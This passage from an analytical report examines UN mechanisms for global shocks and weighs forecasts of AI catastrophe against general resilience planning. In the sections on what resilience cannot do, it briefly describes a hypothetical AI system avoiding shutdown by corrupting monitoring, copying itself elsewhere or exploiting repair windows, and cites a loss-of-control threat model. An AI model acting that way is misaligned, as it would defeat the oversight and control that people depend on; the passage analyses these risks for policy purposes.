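A hypothetical case shows what the platform could and could not do. Criminals use AI agents to find and exploit a flaw in software that controls power grids in eight countries with a combined population of 600 million. Electricity fails in all eight within an hour. Hospitals switch to generators, card payments stop and ports can no longer unload food.

On the first day, grid operators and national cyber agencies would cut off infected networks and restart plants by hand, with no UN involvement. Meanwhile, the Secretary-General would have to judge whether the blackout was a complex global shock. The eight countries have about 7.5 per cent of the world's people, which may or may not be a large enough share. But the harm would clearly have spread across sectors, and there may be no good alternative to the platform. Guterres conceded that international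 arrangements for some kinds of shock are weak or do not exist, and respondents to the risk survey put cybersecurity breakdown among the risks for which institutions were least prepared.

The consultations would become much harder if investigators suspected a government. If that government had a permanent seat on the Security Council, it could veto action there but could not veto the platform, since the Secretary-General only has to consult. However, the platform was meant to support the Council, not duplicate its role, so it could organise relief but would be poorly suited to deciding who was to blame.

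If the Secretary-General went ahead on the third day, the software's maker might commit to repairing every affected system, including those of utilities that had stopped paying for support. An AI company might agree to close the attackers' accounts and share its logs. Richer countries could send engineers and generators, and development banks could lend money. All of this would be useful, but it would depend on what participants chose to offer. The platform could not order a company to withdraw a model, and if the attackers ran a downloaded model on their own computers, the company would have no account to close.

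The United Nations risk report includes a hopeful scenario in which governments and companies fix a worldwide cybersecurity breakdown within hours. The platform would probably be too slow to help with that. It would be most valuable in the following weeks, when food and medicine ran short in countries that could not afford to replace them. The Secretary-General could let it lapse once services had recovered.

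### Objections, and what governments accepted

*Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman 2024), written for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, collected the objections to the proposal for emergency platforms. The most vocal support came from western and northern Europe. The strongest critics were China and the G77, a large group of developing countries, though none of them seems to have rejected the idea entirely.

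Some developing countries worried about sovereignty, since the Secretary-General could declare an emergency that affected them and bring in outsiders. Guterres replied that each state would keep primary responsibility for people on its territory. This is convincing about relief, because the platform could not force anyone to accept help. It is less convincing about the declaration itself, because the brief requires the Secretary-General to consult governments but not to obtain their consent. If a government wanted to hide an accident at a state AI laboratory, its neighbours would have good reason to want that rule, even though the government itself would have reason to dislike it.

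Critics also suspected that a crisis would count as global only once it hurt rich countries. The suspicion was reasonable, because the brief suggests judging severity partly by global economic indicators, which give more weight to rich economies. A simple headcount would not favor rich countries, since most people live in poorer ones.

Some critics said the platform would duplicate the emergency coordination that UN agencies already do. Guterres answered that it would handle high-level meetings and advocacy and leave operations to the agencies. Other critics said that the Secretary-General already had the authority to do this, and events in 2022 partly support them. In April of that year Guterres set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance, with six heads of state and government as its champions, and the General Assembly welcomed it the following month. Guterres, however, concluded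 from the same period that the UN needed something more predictable. A standing protocol would surely save some time, but the brief gives no estimate of how much. Guterres also did not ask for a new fund, which led some critics to call the platform a public relations exercise.

Governments narrowed the proposal as they negotiated the Pact for the Future, the summit's main agreement. The January 2024 draft encouraged the Secretary-General to convene "an Emergency Platform". By May this had become "emergency platforms", plural and lowercase, to make clear that there would be no single institution. The July draft added a principle of national consent. In August the negotiators changed the Secretary-General's role from coordinating the whole multilateral system to promoting its coordination, and asked for the protocols to go to governments for consideration. Even so, Hoffman expected the summit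 to approve some version of the mechanism.

Action 54 of the Pact asks the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response to complex global shocks, "within existing authorities" and without duplicating the work of other bodies. Governments did not give the Secretary-General advance permission to convene a response, and they did not adopt the proposed duty of agencies and international lenders to report to the Secretary-General during a shock. The practical loss may be smaller than it looks, because a Secretary-General can still improvise a group like the one formed in 2022, and officials can write protocols and keep a roster without a new mandate.

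*Action 54(a)*, a United Nations page that tracks progress, reports that officials set up an internal task team in 2025 and finished a short "elements paper" that mapped existing mechanisms and set out definitions. They planned to consult governments in the last quarter of the year, but the page records no outcome. In its risk report, the UN had also promised to finish operating procedures for complex global shocks by December 2025.

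### The Declaration on Future Generations

Guterres had more success with the Declaration, which leaders adopted at the summit as an annex to the Pact. The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) contains ten principles, thirteen pledges and nine actions, on subjects from peace and gender equality to migration and the return of museum pieces. One pledge is to harness the benefits of "existing, new and emerging technologies" and reduce their risks through governance "at all levels". Most of that pledge concerns the gap between rich and poor countries in access to technology. The Declaration mentions neither AI nor existential risk.

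Earlier drafts of the declaration were somewhat closer to this report's subject. The table compares the final text with two of them, the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations*, which was the starting point for negotiation, and the later *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations*.

| Subject | Zero draft | REV2 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of reducing risk | "forecasting and foresight" | "evidence-based planning and foresight" | As in REV2 |
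| Present challenges | "more foreseeable than in the past" | Phrase gone | Phrase gone |
| Technology | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" | "responsible and ethical use" |
| Reference to the Global Digital Compact | Yes | Yes, still under negotiation | None |
| Special Envoy | Option to "encourage" an appointment | Option to "request" one | "Take note" of the proposal |

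Foresight usually means exploring possible futures without giving probabilities, so with the first change the negotiators removed the only explicit mention of forecasting. But the drafts don't explain why, and the final text still calls for "stronger anticipatory risk analyses", which could include forecasts. Dropping the claim about foreseeable challenges was probably an improvement, because it followed a mention of population trends, which are much easier to predict than technology.

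The later changes matter more for AI. After REV2, governments dropped the demand that technology be "safe" and "secure". They also dropped the reference to the Compact, where they had dealt with AI, so the Declaration itself expresses no concern about AI.

Advocates had wanted something quite different. *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023) asked for a short text on sustainability, emerging technology, existential risk and long-term development. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher known for work on existential risk, was a co-author. The paper identified advanced AI and synthetic biology as special concerns, and mentioned the danger of powerful AI systems that are not aligned with human values. It called for experts to pool their evidence, as climate scientists do for the UN's climate panel, with the help of tested forecasting methods. It also wanted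 the definition of existential risk to include unlikely disasters, and warned that governments would be tempted to add "parochial interests and pet issues".

That is more or less what happened, though the advocates got some of what they wanted. The Declaration defines future generations as those that do not yet exist, which separates them from today's young people, as Hale and colleagues had urged. It also provides for a review. A text that nearly every government could accept was likely to be broad, and vague wording on technology does little harm if another agreement covers AI. This defence of the Declaration is weaker for existential risk, which leaders mentioned in the opening of the Pact but did not assign to any new institution.

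The Special Envoy was supposed to speak for future generations across the UN. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, reports that soon after the summit a senior UN official promised the appointment "in the coming weeks". But in June 2025 the governments' budget committee declined to fund the post. The UN's tracking page for the commitment, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the terms of reference as complete and the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and continuing reforms.

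Tilbury sees more promise in less visible work, such as a planned network of contact people in UN agencies and a group of supportive governments convened by Jamaica and the Netherlands. Such groups can keep the subject under discussion, but they have no budget comparable to that of an envoy's office. The General Assembly will review the Declaration in 2028. Because the text sets no measurable targets, reviewers will find it easier to count meetings and new posts than to judge whether future people are safer.

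### Where the UN addresses AI by name

The Global Digital Compact, the Pact's other annex, deals with AI directly. In it, leaders agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on how to govern it. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, limited them to non-military AI, and scheduled the first dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's forty members, with the United States voting against.

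## Forecasting AI catastrophe or building general resilience

None of the UN texts described so far gives a probability for an AI catastrophe. Longtermist writers have published such figures for years because their reasoning depends on them.

### The argument from the size of the future

The argument depends on how many people are still to be born. If humanity lasts another million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, with 100 million births a year, that number is 100 trillion, or about 12,500 for each person now alive. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1 per cent worse if only the living count, but thousands of times worse if the unborn count too and the survivors of the first war would eventually rebuild. On the same numbers, lowering the chance of extinction by one in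 a million is worth 100 million lives in expectation.

Extinction destroys the same future whatever causes it, so the size of the loss is not a reason to prioritize AI over nuclear war. Priorities depend on how likely each cause is and how much extra effort would reduce that likelihood. A disaster office can work from a list of hazards, but a longtermist with a limited budget needs to estimate these probabilities.

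Human extinction would kill eight billion living people, so even a government that cares only about its present citizens should want to know whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. The loss of future generations is harder to weigh, because many people doubt that someone who is never born has lost anything, and nobody knows how long or how good the future will be.

The best-known figures come from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Ord added that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3 to 30 per cent for AI. The figures include collapses from which humanity never recovers, although some later works, such as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), restate them as chances of extinction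 by 2100. They are Ord's own informed judgements and are not based on a record of past cases.

### The 2022 tournament and later estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tried to improve on individual guesses by having people with different views debate. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and debate over four months in 2022. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

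The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster put these at 9 and 1 per cent. The two groups differed most over AI, where the median estimates for extinction were 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds as a result of the debate.

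Readers of the announcement found reasons for caution. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and longtermism is popular in that movement. Half the experts dropped out. In a companion survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. One of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on people who were used to thinking about probability, but nobody had measured how much smaller.

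The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of forecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about a slow future, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 per cent in the slow future and 5 per cent in the rapid one.

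Other groups gave much higher estimates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled 59 people before a conference on existential risk in February 2026, and their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a slightly reworded question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The audience's median answer was roughly ten times the researchers'.

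| Who answered | Event | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI | No date | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |
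| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI | No date | 40–60% |

These rows measure different things. For example, a world in which humanity lives comfortably under the rule of AI systems would count in only some of them. The choice of respondents matters at least as much, because most people who attend a conference on existential risk already think the risk is high.

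Some prominent warnings are not forecasts in the strict sense. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano's knowledge of the field makes this alarming, but nobody could score it later because it gives no specific probability or time frame.

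### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction by 2100, and nobody would survive to score one that came true, so accuracy has to be judged on shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Experts underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it badly. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts at 8.6 per cent. AI reached it in July 2025. Across that question and three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

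Multiplied together, the four results favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one. This figure overstates the evidence, because the same general improvement in language models contributed to all four. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view by nearly four to one.

But across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and the typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to be $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it was $7.50. Perhaps experts expect fast change in whatever they study, which would explain why they did better on AI but worse on hydrogen.

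The institute found no significant link between how accurately people answered the 38 short-run questions and how worried they were about long-run risk, which makes it harder to settle the argument about extinction by looking at forecasters' track records.

Forecasts made since 2022 have had the same fault. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd, who expects faster progress than most,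 had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress may also underestimate the risk of catastrophe. The 2026 panel thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely, and these forecasters give that scenario too little weight. However, Todd also reports that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI capabilities have advanced faster than their effects on the world, and a catastrophe would be one of those effects, so forecasts that were too low for capabilities may not be too low for catastrophe.

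AI systems may soon supply much cheaper forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how quickly their accuracy falls as questions become more unusual. Human extinction is an extremely unusual question, so accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to it.

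### A worked example

The practical question is how much harm a bad estimate would do. Suppose a government compares four threats over the next 25 years, using invented numbers, and considers one general plan for backup power, food reserves and emergency communications. The plan would prevent 10 per cent of deaths in a pandemic, 40 per cent in harvest failures, 50 per cent in a solar storm and 1 per cent in an AI catastrophe.

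| Threat | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Expected deaths the plan prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 1 in 10 | 50 million | 5 million | 500,000 |
| Failed harvests | 1 in 10 | 30 million | 3 million | 1.2 million |
| Solar storm that wrecks power grids | 1 in 20 | 40 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| AI, low estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 million | 10,000 |
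| AI, high estimate | 1 in 20 | 1 billion | 50 million | 500,000 |

AI ranks last of the four risks on the low estimate, but on the high estimate it ranks first and outweighs the other three combined by five to one. The government would buy the same generators and grain in either case, and the plan would prevent 2.71 million expected deaths on the low estimate and 3.2 million on the high one. A fiftyfold increase in the risk from AI therefore raises the plan's value by less than a fifth.

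Even if a plan is worth buying on both estimates, it may not be the best use of the money. Suppose the same sum could pay for safety work that cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. That would prevent 100,000 expected deaths on the low estimate, far fewer than the plan, and 5 million on the high one, which is more. The two options are equally good when the chance of an AI catastrophe is 3 per cent, so the government only needs to know whether the chance is above or below that. But the 2026 panel's medians for 2050 are on either side of this threshold, at 1 and 5 per cent.

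The result also depends heavily on how well the plan works against AI. If it prevented a tenth of the deaths from an AI catastrophe instead of a hundredth, it would save an expected 7.7 million lives on the high estimate, more than the safety work. A longtermist would also count people not yet born. If one AI catastrophe in a hundred ended in extinction, and the future would otherwise hold 100 trillion people, even the low estimate would imply an expected loss of a billion lives. AI would then be the largest threat on either estimate, unless one of the others could also end humanity.

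### What resilience can do without a forecast

Advocates of resilience can point to the weak evidence for these probabilities, described above. In 2019 UNDRR criticised models that relied too much on a calm past, and AI catastrophe has no past record to rely on. But deciding how much to stockpile also requires a judgement about probability, even if nobody writes it down. A country that stores food for three months rather than three years has judged that a three-year famine is unlikely or too expensive to prepare for. Poor evidence is a good reason to use wide ranges and prefer plans that work across them, but it does little to justify leaving the judgement unstated, where nobody can challenge it.

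A better argument for general resilience is that many disasters strike the same weak points. A hospital generator works whether a storm, a hacker or a faulty AI system cut the power. The 2026 panel's forecasts give this some support. The median expert put the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, at 62 per cent by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Backup systems help in those cases, but they help less against an engineered virus, and a backup that runs the same software as the main system may fail at the same moment.

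General resilience is also easier for governments to agree on than a forecast. Governments that disagree completely about AI can still agree to store grain, and they accepted the general wording on foresight in the Declaration on Future Generations when they would surely have rejected a numerical forecast. But such agreement lasts only until governments have to spend money or accept someone else's authority. Some of the agreement on the Declaration was easy because it commits nobody to spending. The Emergency Platform was also a general preparation for any kind of shock, and governments cut it back because it would have given the Secretary-General more power.

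### What it cannot do

Preventing a catastrophe, unlike recovering from one, requires a suspected cause. People screen DNA orders because they worry about engineered pathogens, and they test AI models for deception because they think the models might deceive. But they can identify a possible cause without estimating its probability, so prevention can begin with little forecasting. Probabilities matter later, when funders must choose between testing models and screening DNA.

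Resilience is also useless after extinction, but the usual reply is that most paths to extinction pass through a smaller catastrophe first. A pandemic that kills nine people in ten leaves hundreds of millions alive, and whether they recover may depend on seed stores, radios and working farms. Resilience can therefore make a catastrophe less likely to end in extinction, which gives longtermists reason to fund it. This argument fails if whatever killed most people is still active and seeking out the survivors.

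The hardest case for resilience is an AI system that works to defeat the response. Unlike a flood, such a system could look for weaknesses in the defenses. A capable system trying to avoid shutdown might corrupt the monitoring, copy itself elsewhere beforehand, or act while the backup was under repair. Armies and banks already prepare for intelligent opponents, and some of their methods would also apply to AI, such as manual controls that no software can reach.

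*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) develops this idea by describing a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control once some trigger occurs. People may create this state by giving a system broad powers in a high-stakes setting. Limiting those powers lowers the risk without anyone having to predict the trigger, much as keeping houses off the shore does for tsunamis. But the *Playbook* also acknowledges that AI systems might create this state themselves, and predicts that growing capabilities will erode whatever resilience exists. Ordinary precautions might be enough against a system only slightly cleverer than its operators, but it is hard to see why they would be enough against one that is far cleverer. Preventing the creation of such a system, or making it safe beforehand, looks like the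 only dependable defence.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Several writers have tried to join the two approaches. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) argues that research on existential risk concentrates too much on hazards with a single dramatic origin. It says an existential catastrophe might also result from undramatic weaknesses in technology and institutions, none of which would look existential alone. The paper classifies these weaknesses using the concepts of vulnerability and exposure from disaster studies, and warns that focusing narrowly on dramatic hazards could leave societies more fragile. This approach usefully widens the search for risks, but almost any social problem makes a society more fragile, so the resulting list is very long and needs to be prioritized.

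In a more hostile criticism, *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that a small and unrepresentative group had built the field on contestable values, including a strong form of longtermism and great hopes for technology, and on methods that neglected vulnerability and relied on unreliable numbers. They wanted more varied methods and more democratic control over which risks to run. One reply is that the field was already more diverse than the part they criticised, and another is that people can oppose the death of everyone alive without accepting longtermism. Neither reply addresses their point about who decides which risks to run. The people who would bear the risk of an AI catastrophe should decide how much of it to accept for the sake of AI's benefits, even though a vote cannot settle how likely a catastrophe is.

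*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies systems analysis directly to AI. In the familiar, decisive type, a superintelligent system (one that surpasses human intelligence) causes an abrupt event that kills humanity or permanently cripples it. Ord's definition requires catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". In the accumulative type, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

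Kasirzadeh illustrates the second type with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

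One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and people recovered. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is evidence that harm can spread quickly, but not that it would be permanent, and the world did recover. The collapse in the story is irreversible mainly because of the war at the end. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring for early signs that a threshold is near, but does not say where the thresholds are, so for now anyone monitoring would not know when to raise the alarm.

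The distinction is still useful for policy. Kasirzadeh recommends managing decisive risks through central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and accumulative risks through a network of specialised watchdogs that share data. The two types of risk may also combine, since a hostile AI system could more easily take over a divided society with AI in every power station.

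### Systemic-risk methods applied to AI

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) draws on finance and nuclear safety to separate four levels of danger: one model that everybody uses, several models that fail together, models built into large platforms, and models built into institutions such as courts and banks. The first resembles UNDRR's example of linked harvests. Suppose ten countries run their power grids on the same AI model, which fails badly one year in a hundred. Ten unrelated models with the same failure rate would cause as many failures on average, but with a shared model all ten grids fail in the same year and no neighbour can send help. A systems analyst would need probabilities to say how much this matters.

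*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines systemic risks as those that arise when AI systems interact with each other and with society, even if every system works as designed. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of environmental risks, adds that optimisation by AI can gradually weaken resilience.

The closest thing to UNDRR's approach is the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for measuring how well a country could cope. It takes its definition of vulnerability partly from UNDRR and adds coping capacity, which covers the immediate response to a shock, and adaptive capacity, which covers longer-term changes that make harm less likely or less severe. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, the indicators might be a country's reliance on digital services, how quickly its organisations install security patches, and how many specialists it is training.

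Gandhi and colleagues tried the scheme on Australia using public data. They found specific gaps, including in medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and cybersecurity practice across government. They did not attempt an overall score in this first trial, and found it hard to say whether Australia's resilience was adequate without comparable results for other countries or an agreed ideal. The trial covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks in which people misuse AI, but not how a country would cope with an AI system acting on its own. They propose using the scheme in addition to tests of the AI models themselves, which seems right.

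### Where the two sides disagree

The disagreement is partly about words. Foresight explores several futures and forecasting assigns probabilities, but the 2026 panel did both when it described a slow and a rapid future and asked for the odds in each. People who worry most about extinction also do not insist on prediction. In memos written for the February 2026 conference, participants broadly agreed that being ready for several futures matters more than predicting which one arrives.

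The UN's concern for future generations resembles longtermism more in vocabulary than in substance. On both views, people not yet born have a claim on the living. The Declaration lists that claim among many others without assigning it a weight, whereas a longtermist who adds up all possible future lives will conclude that it outweighs nearly everything else. Both views would support a cheap measure against pandemics, but they would differ on an expensive measure that slightly lowers the chance of extinction if the same money could relieve poverty now.

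Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found one camp that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Many of these experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, so some of the disagreement may shrink as they learn more. If AI remains a tool, its disasters will mostly resemble other disasters, and general resilience will do much to limit the harm. If it becomes an agent with its own aims, governments will need to judge how likely it is to turn against them before they give it control of the power grid.
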